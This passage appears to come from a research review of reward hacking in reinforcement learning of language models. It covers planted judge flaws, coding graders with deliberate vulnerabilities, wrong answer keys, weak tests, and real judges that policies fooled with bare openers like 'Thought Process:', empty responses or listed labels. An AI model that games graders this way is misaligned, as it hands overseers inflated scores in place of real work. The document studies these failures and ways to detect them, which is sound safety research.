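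A second set of runs kept "silver" as the secret word and varied how the visible task was scored. Each task had checkable requirements, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. When a response had to meet every requirement, which the model almost never managed, half of the responses contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest requirement counted, the model already had a perfect score, and half of the responses contained "silver" by step 47. The model could gradually improve when the score was the average over all requirements or over seven of them, and half of the responses contained "silver" by steps 58 and 77, respectively.

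The secret word matters most when every response in a group has the same visible score, whether perfect or zero, because nothing else then sets the responses apart. Prime Intellect also added a ban on the letter "v", which rules out "silver". This made the exploit easier to learn, because it kept the visible score low and left the secret reward as the easiest way to gain reward.

Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting, so the smaller gaps may be chance. The timing of the exploit was unstable in another of its tests, which added a line to the prompt allowing the model to optimise for any scoring pattern. The line brought the exploit forward from step 64 to step 51 in the 1B model, but the 3B model with the same line did not exploit the word within 100 steps.

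### Planted preferences in a judge

A language model judge can have subtler preferences than a preference for keywords. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences one at a time. One judge scored each response against a written list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response showed a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a fixed structure, a warm closing phrase, and praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for each feature on two collections of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

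The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had visibly inflated the average score and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. They also measured how the feature related to honest success during the first 60 steps, using the odds that a good response had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did. An odds ratio above 1 means that good responses were more likely to have the feature.

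| Tasks and planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Final score on the matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, warm closing | not given | never | not given |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
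| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, fixed structure | not given | never | not given |

Within each collection, the policy took longer to exploit features that were less associated with good work. Wang and colleagues explain that a feature with a high odds ratio spreads along with the good responses that contain it, before the bonus itself has much effect. The odds ratio and the conditional advantage measure nearly the same thing and indicate similar harm. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio in both collections, and the models that learned it ended below the untrained model. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one, and training without a planted preference raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. The medical models that learned the other two features ended slightly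 above the untrained model, as in a plateau.

In the OLMo runs, harmful phrases that were relatively rare at the start disappeared, but here self-praise took over after more than 450 steps. One difference is that the bonus was added to the honest score, so a response could receive both.

The authors guess that the two features the policy never exploited were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them. They also found that an exploit can spread slowly after the policy discovers it. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time, except with the fixed structure, where it succeeded 66% of the time. In training, the structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, and the delay was about the same with a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. With one run per setting, three odds ratios per collection are too few to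 determine the relationship precisely.

### Exploits the policy almost never tries

The research group EleutherAI built a harder test and had trouble getting models to exploit its graders at all. *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, the group's set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a grader vulnerable to it, and a secure grader checks whether the program really works. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to changing the test inputs to cases the program already handles. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could work out the flaw.

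EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training setup. It measured exploitation as the gap between the vulnerable grader's reward and the secure grader's, and this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that growth didn't come from exploitation, because graders with too few tests also passed buggy programs that contained no exploit. The models learned to exploit at a high rate only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, which EleutherAI considered too unlike ordinary training.

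Lack of skill doesn't fully explain this. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits of 13 other kinds when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%, even though exploiting the flaws was rewarded every time.

In a follow-up on GPT-OSS 20B, EleutherAI replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on exploits, partly because the learning curve was more predictable. At the first checkpoint, the model produced two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, about an eighth of the rate at which "Tuesday" appeared in the forest stories. The early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was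 true of only 16.7% of 192. Because the model was fine-tuned on exploits, these figures don't show how reinforcement learning would proceed, but they do show that a policy can produce its first exploits without any reasoning about the grader. A reward would reinforce those responses as readily as deliberate ones.

### Frequency, payoff and scarcity

A single experiment measured both the starting frequency and the payoff and used them to make predictions. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used judges with natural flaws and planted the exploiting behaviour in the policy instead. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the 14 known kinds of response that fool judges, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Three control runs without planting also showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore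 fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with these patterns, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the number of responses per step, multiplied by the share of responses that contain the pattern and by the share of those that the judge accepts. If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of 256 responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about six rewarded responses per step. Of their 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took off first in only 6 of those 12, and the one that the policy wrote most often in only 2. The time until takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within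 the 300 steps.

Exposure predicts which exploit comes first, though a different one may replace it. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more reliably overtook the first one. By then the first pattern filled most groups, so the average reward was close to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a more reliably accepted pattern could earn more than that. In three further runs, each with just two planted patterns, the pattern that took over had a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46, so a low starting exposure does not rule out a later takeover.

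How often the policy could earn reward honestly mattered as much as its exposure to the flaw. Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, of which the policy initially solved 16.6%, and easy ones, of which it solved 76.1%. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, 7 had an exploit only on the hard problems, and no pair had one only on the easy problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed about a fifth of responses on the hard problems and nearly two thirds on the easy ones. A pass in a group of eight therefore gave a larger advantage on the hard problems, about 1.9 compared with about 0.7.

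This seems to contradict Prime Intellect's finding that its model exploited the secret word faster when the visible task was too easy. But the secret word adds reward even to a perfect response. A lone bracket replaces the answer and can earn at most what a correct answer earns, so it gains little where correct answers are common. To judge whether easy tasks protect against a flaw, a developer needs to know whether one response can earn both the honest reward and the false one.

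### How close planted flaws come to real ones

The experimenters mostly chose triggers that a small model already produced or could produce on request, so the flaws were easier to discover than ones that take skill to use. In another respect the tests were milder than training against a real judge, because most runs had a single planted flaw and a real judge may have several. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, another pattern took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

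Most of the policies had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest that any of these groups trained by reinforcement learning against a planted flaw was OLMo3-32B. The full range of delay, plateau and collapse has been confirmed with an exact oracle reward only on a single family of arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents, which use tools to work through long tasks.

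These studies also did not compare a few environments with many. Their closest evidence on scale is the arithmetic runs, in which the planted rule applied to all 32,000 problems and the model learned it despite the variety of problems. No run had a flaw in only some of the graders. The keyword that was rewarded half the time is a partial substitute, since on average it gives the same reward as a flaw that half of the graders share, and neither model exploited it. But that keyword was rewarded at random, whereas if the flawed graders were tied to recognisable tasks, a policy could learn to use the keyword only on those tasks.

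## Training on wrong answer keys and weak tests

Most of the errors that developers inherit with a dataset each affect only one task, such as a wrong answer in a key or a programming exercise with too few tests. Researchers have trained models on such errors in mathematics, database queries and short programs. The harm they measured ranges from a loss of a fifth of a percentage point to performance worse than the untrained model's.

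### What a fixed error does to its own task

Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and spreads the other 50% over many different mistakes. The table compares four graders for this task, with groups of 16 rollouts.

| Grader | Correct responses that pass | Wrong responses that pass | J | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 100% | 0% | 1 | 97% |
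| Key contains the common mistake | 0% | 37.5% | −0.375 | 99.7% |
| Key contains a random number that one response in 1,000 matches | 0% | 0.1% | −0.001 | 1.6% |
| Weak tests that also pass the common mistake | 100% | 37.5% | 0.625 | nearly 100% |

A wrong answer key rejects every correct response, so J on that task equals minus the share of wrong responses that match the key and can never be positive. Weak tests may pass the same mistake, but they also pass correct responses, so J stays above zero unless every wrong response passes.

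The growth equation used earlier for exploits gives the final accuracy in each case. The share of correct responses rises to 100% with a correct key and falls to 0% when the key contains the common mistake. Under the weak tests, correct responses and the common mistake earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at two to three and accuracy levels off at 40%, twice the starting level.

### A dataset of wrong keys that was partly right

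In the best-known test of wrong answer keys, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys made from the model's own wrong answers. The model's final accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of the accuracy reached with correct keys, which seemed to show that wrong keys do little harm. The paper also reported gains from random rewards.

Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some were valid answers missing from the original key, and others were equivalent forms of the right answer that the checker had missed. To clean the whole dataset, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a symbolic checker to compare the supposedly wrong keys with that list, and had a GPT-5 judge look for equivalent answers that the checker had missed. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. In a final sample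 of 100, they found no errors by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

They trained the same model on the cleaned set for three passes, using plain GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. When every answer key was wrong, the model's final accuracy was lower than with clean keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box did at least as well as the one trained on wrong keys, so the latter may have learned little beyond formatting.

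Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. But in the MBPP experiments with redrawn errors, the loss rose steeply only as J approached zero.

The correct keys hidden in the original dataset probably explain only part of the earlier, milder result. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the share of wrong keys, a dataset with 84% wrong keys should produce a loss of about 8 points, but Shao, Li and colleagues reported a gap of less than 5%. Either the loss grows faster near 100% wrong keys or something else differed between the two experiments.

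### The model's own mistakes and random numbers

Keys made from the model's mistakes were easier to satisfy than correct ones, and the average training reward was 149% higher. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for what it already tends to do and so reduces its incentive to try anything else. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower on average than with correct keys. When given several attempts at each problem, the trained model had a solve rate up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

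The responses also became shorter, by 5.2 to 23.9% across noise levels compared with clean training. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens (word fragments) to 932 when all keys were wrong. This suggests that the single-task errors had something in common. Each wrong key rewards a different answer, but many may reward the same habit of settling for the first answer that comes up, and would then act like a shared flaw.

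Gupta and Joshi classify these wrong keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That is hard to reconcile with their own definition of an exploitable flaw, since the high training reward shows that the policy often produced the rewarded answers. However, it could not use one problem's wrong answer on the next problem.

When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer key with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though they stopped after two passes to avoid a worse collapse. By the table's arithmetic, random keys should be nearly harmless, but the experiment's settings suggest how the damage could happen. A response that gives any whole number in that range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the key. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 responses, so on average about one response per step was rewarded by chance.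 A response that is the only one rewarded in its group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and the rest of the batch gave no useful signal. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales up weak gradients, would have turned these chance rewards into updates of ordinary size.

Wrong keys that the model cannot match do less damage when other keys are right. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these inactive labels. Active labels are wrong keys that the model can produce. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some keys with strings that the model was unlikely to write.

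| Share of unmatchable keys | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Gain over the untrained model (24.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 19.7 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 11.3 |

The gain at 50% is 57% of the gain at 10%, and there are 56% as many usable keys. Unmatchable keys seem to waste rollouts in proportion to their number, and the model still learns from the rest. The close match may be partly luck, because the gain at 30% is somewhat lower than this rule predicts.

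### Human mistakes in database queries

Both of these studies used errors chosen by the experimenters. Zhu and Kang instead tested errors that people had made by accident. They used Text2SQL, in which a model translates a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results. Zhu and Kang drew 600 training tasks at random from BIRD, a widely used collection. One author proposed corrections and a second checked them. They found that 372 of the reference queries (62%) were wrong.

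They then trained five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters on the original tasks and on the corrected ones. Models trained on the original tasks were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a benchmark whose errors a third party had corrected. The five include DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-OSS models as well as two Qwen models, so doubts about what Qwen models learn from faulty rewards apply less here than in most experiments on grader error.

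Still, the comparison covers only an extreme case. More than half of the references were wrong, and ten passes with 16 rollouts gave the policy 160 attempts at each task, so it had many chances to learn which answers a wrong reference rewards. People who write references for ambiguous questions may also misread them in similar ways. Some of the 372 errors would then share a pattern that the policy could apply to other tasks, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of such patterns from the effect of isolated mistakes.

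### Weak tests on short programs

Gaps in test suites are the other common fixed error. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list might fail when every number is negative, and tests that don't include such a list would miss the bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how such gaps affect training by comparing two sets of runs on the same 250 MBPP exercises, which differed only in the tests used for reward. One set used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used the tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. The author preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

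The first model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 400 steps with five random seeds per set of tests. The extended tests were then used to score all the models on 292 exercises not used in training. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extended ones, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new exercises. The upper bound on this 0.20-point gap was 0.75 points at 95% confidence, within the 1.5-point margin the author had set in advance.

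The small gap is less reassuring because the models' gains were also small. Training improved held-out scores by about 2 points overall, with gains of 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of exercises. The 0.20-point gap is a tenth of the overall gain, its upper bound is more than a third, and the 1.5-point margin is about three quarters. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but it doesn't show that the weak tests left learning intact.

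A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones may still be correct, because the extended tests have faults too. The author classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs, using written rules approved case by case. About 48% of the programs were actually wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed because of defective extra tests, inputs that the exercise did not allow, differences in convention, or time limits. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the rules became stricter. The same audit gave 45% for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 63% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, though the Llama audit was less thorough.

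### Existing mistakes or learned exploits

In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no statistically significant trend. Their share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek, and it did not grow in new 800-step runs with these two models. The DeepSeek runs were sensitive enough to detect a modest rise, but the Llama runs would have missed an increase of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

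The author concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. On 9 of the 11 exercises with the most persistent false positives, the characteristic wrong output was already at least as common in the base models' false positives as in the trained models'. On the exercise with the most false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single program that passed. A search for typical signs of cheating also found none.

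A flat share of false positives among rewarded responses is weaker evidence than it appears. The growth equation predicts a flat share because false positives and correct programs earn the same reward and together displace programs that fail. False positives can therefore become more common among all responses without becoming more common among rewarded ones. In the 800-step Llama runs, their share of all responses rose slightly by one estimate, but by a second estimate the rise was not distinguishable from zero.

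Every exploit in the planted-flaw experiments also began with training selecting responses the model already produced. Those exploits spread because the same behaviour earned a reward on thousands of problems. In the MBPP tests, by contrast, each gap rewarded a different bug, so reinforcing one bug did little to earn reward on the next exercise. Larger models and longer tasks could change this if one shortcut worked in many test suites, and the author limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises.

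### Finding the leaks before training

The policy's mistakes predate training, so a developer can look for them in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit that samples 16 solutions per exercise from the model before training and measures what share of those passing the original tests fail the extended ones. The rank correlation between this score and the share of false positives during training was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the exercises. On the 77 training exercises the audit flagged for Qwen, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

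The audit is least reliable on hard exercises. Each of the three models had one exercise with a perfect audit score where more than half of the rewarded programs were later found to be false positives. Before training, the models had passed the original tests on these exercises in only one, four and one of 16 attempts, which left too few passing programs to check. Hard exercises also have the fewest correct programs to compete with false positives. Checking the programs written during training revealed leaks in another 74 exercises, but they barely changed the estimated total.

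The audit also needs a second, stronger set of tests. For a mathematics problem with a wrong key, it would need a second source of answers instead, such as the one Zhu and Kang built with GPT-5 Pro.

### Correct answers that the checker refuses

Natural false negatives are a third kind of fixed error. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured them on Big-Math-RL-Verified, a set of more than 250,000 math problems. They generated four responses to each problem with a 7-billion-parameter model. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly marked answer. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these rejected responses were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the responses that both models judged correct and disagreed with only one.

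This figure is a share of rejections, not the false-negative rate. About a million responses included 87,000 known false negatives, so the checker wrongly rejected roughly a tenth of correct responses, or somewhat more if many responses failed because of their format. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

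False negatives were more common in training on 5,000 hard problems, at around 20% of rollouts. Early in training, the checker found no correct response in half of the groups, while the language models found none in only 35%. About 15% of groups therefore contained correct work but produced no update. The policy had learned to avoid the format-based false negatives that Egashira and colleagues planted, but here it did not learn to avoid the checker's false negatives within 12 passes. This is probably because the accepted wording differs between answer keys, so no single change of style satisfies them all.

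To measure the harm from the checker's errors, Xu and colleagues trained two models with the rule-based checker alone and again with TinyV added, a small language model that re-examines whatever the checker rejects. A third run used 5,000 other problems whose answers are easy to check. The table gives final accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from questions with hard-to-check answers, and average accuracy across MATH, AMC and Olympiad problems.

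| Model and training | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule-based checker | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checker with TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easily checked problems | 53.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule-based checker | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker with TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easily checked problems | 55.8% | 56.9% |

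Repairing the false negatives helped most on the kind of question where the checker had been rejecting correct answers, with gains of 10.0 and 6.4 points. The gains on the other benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points. These may understate the benefit, because the rule-based checker also graded those benchmarks and would have rejected some correct answers there too.

A developer can avoid false negatives by discarding tasks that are hard to grade. Both models trained on easily checked problems did worst on HardVerify-Math, and their results on the other benchmarks were mixed. In this case, models learned more from hard-to-check problems with a faulty checker than from simpler problems with a reliable one, although the two sets of problems may also differ in other ways.

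### Why the harm differed

Wrong answer keys did measurable damage in mathematics and SQL, while weak tests did little on MBPP. The most plausible explanation is that the two flaws treat correct responses differently. A wrong key accepts a wrong answer and penalises the right one, which moves the policy away from correct work. A weak test suite accepts right answers along with some wrong ones, so the policy keeps some bugs that a better suite would have removed.

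The error rates also differed. The largest losses came from datasets in which 62% to 100% of the keys were wrong, whereas false positives made up only about 15% of rewarded programs on MBPP, and half of those were truly wrong. With 10% wrong keys, the loss in mathematics was 1.5 points, about 15% of the loss with all keys wrong. Relative to what training can teach, this is close to the effect of weak tests, which reduced the gain by a tenth. The two results may contradict each other less than their titles and absolute numbers suggest.

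The effect of wrong answer keys also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted the keys of up to 90% of training problems. Once half or more of the keys were wrong, Llama models did worse on new mathematics problems and Qwen models did worse on new graph puzzles. The Llama models' training reward was nearly the same at every error rate, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were fitting the wrong keys. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science, which feature heavily in their pre-training. This is consistent with the losses that Zhu and Kang measured, because a model can improve and still end up worse than one trained on correct keys.

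### More tasks at the same error rate

Training on correctly keyed tasks can help the policy solve wrongly keyed ones. Yang and colleagues found that when half the answer keys were wrong, accuracy on wrongly keyed problems at first rose almost as fast as on correctly keyed ones, and fell behind only later. They explain that all problems update the same parameters, so learning to solve one problem helps with similar ones.

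Their theorem gives a condition for this help to prevail. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, G_c and G_n the average strength of the push from correct and wrong keys, and γ a measure of how much learning the right answer on a correctly keyed problem also favours the right answer on a wrongly keyed one. Correct answers gain on wrong ones if

ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

If the two pushes are equally strong, the threshold is 50% for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 0.25. The condition does not depend on the number of tasks, so adding tasks does not move a collection across the threshold if the error rate and the relatedness of the tasks stay the same. The theorem assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the one in the wrong key. Keys made from the model's own mistakes will often violate this assumption, and at ρ = 1 there are no correct keys to help.

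A larger collection can also help by reducing the number of passes over each problem. The run on wrong mathematics keys used 38,400 problem slots, enough to show the model 12,769 problems three times each. With 38,400 different problems, it would have seen each wrong key only once. The share of misleading updates would be the same, but the model would not train on a wrong key again when it already leaned towards that key's answer. The early rise on wrongly keyed problems suggests that fewer passes would help, though how many are safe is unknown.

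Extra tasks should do most to make up for wrong answer keys in models that memorise quickly. Using correct keys, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its best training reward on eight problems after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve much on new ones. The number of problems made little difference for Qwen models on mathematics, so extra tasks would do less to make up for wrong keys in their case.

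Neither the SQL experiment nor the MBPP experiment varied the number of tasks, so they don't show whether training on 600 corrected SQL tasks works better than training on several thousand uncorrected ones. But where errors are concentrated in a few tasks, fixing those tasks takes less work than diluting them with new ones. On MBPP, fixing the tests of the 18 worst exercises out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives. Halving their share by adding tasks would take another 250 exercises whose tests have no gaps.

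## Training against real graders that the model learned to exploit

A judge or general-purpose checker grades every task in a collection, so its flaws are shared across tasks, unlike an error in one task's answer key. In the training runs described here, researchers used such graders as they were, without planting flaws in them.

### Flaws that came with the grader

Zhao and colleagues began studying empty opening phrases because one of their training runs failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 30,000 questions with four responses to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the response and a reference answer, and output yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and a dozen similar openers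 made up most of the rest. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. None of them contained an answer, so the oracle reward must have fallen to almost nothing.

Before training, the judge accepted ten such contentless responses 66.8% of the time on average across five sets of test questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the average rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, which fits that explanation. On a set of open-domain questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts raised the rate on GSM8K to 95.5%, so majority voting did not remove the flaw.

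It is less clear how often the policy wrote a bare opener at the start of training. At the rate Lyu and colleagues measured in their policy before planting any exploits, the 120,000 responses in the failed run would have included about 13. A base model probably stops after its first line more often than their instruction-tuned model did. The KL penalty was also too weak to prevent bare openers from taking over. Its coefficient was 0.01, so the penalty for turning a one-in-a-million response into the only response would be about 0.01 × log(1,000,000) = 0.14, while the judge gave a reward of about 0.9.

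The flaw can also surface much later in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker for mathematics with a judge fine-tuned for the same task. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, the judge was more accurate on fixed data, but training against it produced a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge's reward diverged from the oracle reward near step 450, after which the judge's reward rose while the oracle reward fell. Before training, simple patterns had fooled judges of this type in up to 77.9% of cases. Rule-based checkers missed 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, but at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The policy trained against the rule-based checker ended below its potential, but it had no false positives worth exploiting.

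A third grader in that study, a discriminative model that outputs a score without writing out a verdict, was not exploited. Huang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that applied the rule first and then the model. The hybrid raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%.

Graders that don't use a language model can also be exploited. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) studied inductive logic puzzles, where the solver sees labelled examples and must state a general rule that explains them. The checker was an ordinary deterministic program, but it tested only whether the response assigned the right labels, so a response that listed the labels one by one, with no rule, passed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checker's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. The true score reached a plateau. One model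 that had been through this kind of training listed labels on up to 74% of hard tasks.

The checker tested for something easier than its designers wanted, though it made no labeling errors. The shortcut worked on every puzzle, so all the puzzles shared the flaw. An isomorphic checker, which tests a response against structurally equivalent versions of the puzzle, kept the gap near zero.

### The same run with ten different seeds

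These results mostly come from one or a few runs, so they show that a policy can find a flaw, but not how often it will. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) repeated a training run ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of problems and the responses the policy samples. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, trained for 500 steps on 500 MATH problems using GRPO with groups of four. Each run produced 8,000 responses. The judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a separate, rough check of correctness looked for the reference answer in each response.

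The judge accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers and at most 2% of ordinary wrong ones, which puts J at about 0.98 or higher. Yet in five of the ten runs it rewarded 200 or more wrong responses, the authors' definition of a collapse. The same happened in three of ten runs on GSM8K. Of the 13,190 false positives across all 20 runs, 88% were empty responses. The rest included text that imitated the formatting of a chat.

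The eight collapses had very different outcomes. The table shows four of the GSM8K runs, each with the original judge and with a judge that Li and colleagues retrained to resist such exploits.

| Seed | Wrong responses rewarded, original judge | Share of rewarded responses that were correct | Final average length | Wrong responses rewarded, retrained judge | Final average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
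| 4 | 25 | 95.6% | 142 words | 32 | 149 words |
| 8 | 236 | 80.2% | 34 words | 15 | 47 words |
| 1 | 275 | 81.2% | 40 words | 13 | 97 words |
| 5 | 5,629 | 7.3% | 0 words | 68 | 0 words |

The threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of a run's responses. Seeds 1 and 8 crossed it while four out of five rewarded responses were still correct. Seed 5 collapsed in the stricter sense and produced 85% of the false positives in the ten GSM8K runs with the original judge. On MATH, runs averaged 655 false positives, with a median of 168, so a few runs produced most of them there too.

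Li and colleagues traced one of the MATH collapses step by step. The policy wrote coherent mathematics until about step 149. By step 167 it was repeating fragments of programming terms, and from about step 170 it wrote empty responses. Gupta and Joshi describe the collapses as locked in within about 170 steps, but that timing comes from this one run.

Its numbers also suggest that giving empty responses was not an effective exploit. Of the run's 216 false positives, 200 were empty or nearly empty. The policy produced another 5,280 responses after step 170, so if nearly all of them were empty, the judge accepted only about 4%. Honest attempts did better, since 15.4% of all responses in the ten MATH runs were correct, even with the collapsed runs included. Under the growth equation, empty responses would then become less common. It seems more likely that training destabilised a small model,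 which began giving empty responses and could not recover.

Seed 5 on GSM8K points the same way. Its responses were empty by the end of training with both judges. The original judge rewarded empty responses thousands of times, and the retrained one hardly ever did. Ending with empty responses under both judges could be a coincidence, but it would also occur if the seed led the policy to stop writing and the judge's flaw only determined whether empty responses were rewarded.

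Either way, the update rule explains why a collapsed policy stays collapsed. Once 99% of responses are empty, 96% of groups of four contain only empty responses, and these groups produce no update if the judge gives them all the same score. If 15% of the remaining responses were correct, the policy would write one correct response about every 40 steps, and a collapsed policy probably writes fewer. An exploit can therefore persist after it stops earning reward, because groups rarely contain any other kind of response to compare it with.

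Before lock-in, chance matters most when the exploit is rare. Planted phrases that initially appeared in at least one in twenty responses led to the same outcome with every seed that Egashira and colleagues tried. When the policy produces an exploit only a few times in the first hundred steps, the result depends on which problems those responses answered and whether the judge happened to accept them. Five collapses in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A developer who sees no exploitation in one training run has learned little about the next, even with the same grader and data.

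The policy's ability also affects how likely it is to learn an exploit. Li and colleagues replaced the small policy with Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems and judge. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold, and 85% of rewarded responses were correct. The larger model solved more problems, so empty responses competed with more reward from correct answers. Lyu and colleagues found the same contrast between easy and hard problems.

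### Retraining the judge

Li and colleagues retrained the 30-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy wording, which the judge had to accept. It had to reject the other half, which were ordinary wrong answers and strings that a search had found to fool judges, some alone and some embedded in plausible solutions. With the retrained judge, mean false positives fell from 655 to 42 on MATH and from 665 to 27 on GSM8K, and none of the 20 runs reached 200. False positives from empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74.

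Retraining clearly reduced the judge's false positives and reliably stopped it from rewarding silence, but the improvement in training was smaller. The share of correct responses rose from 15.4% to 19.0% on MATH and from 6.2% to 12.8% on GSM8K. Retraining did not reliably stop the policy from falling silent. Two of the ten MATH runs still ended with an average length below 30 words, compared with five for the original judge, and chance could easily produce that difference. Zero collapses in 20 runs is also consistent with a true collapse rate of up to about 14%.

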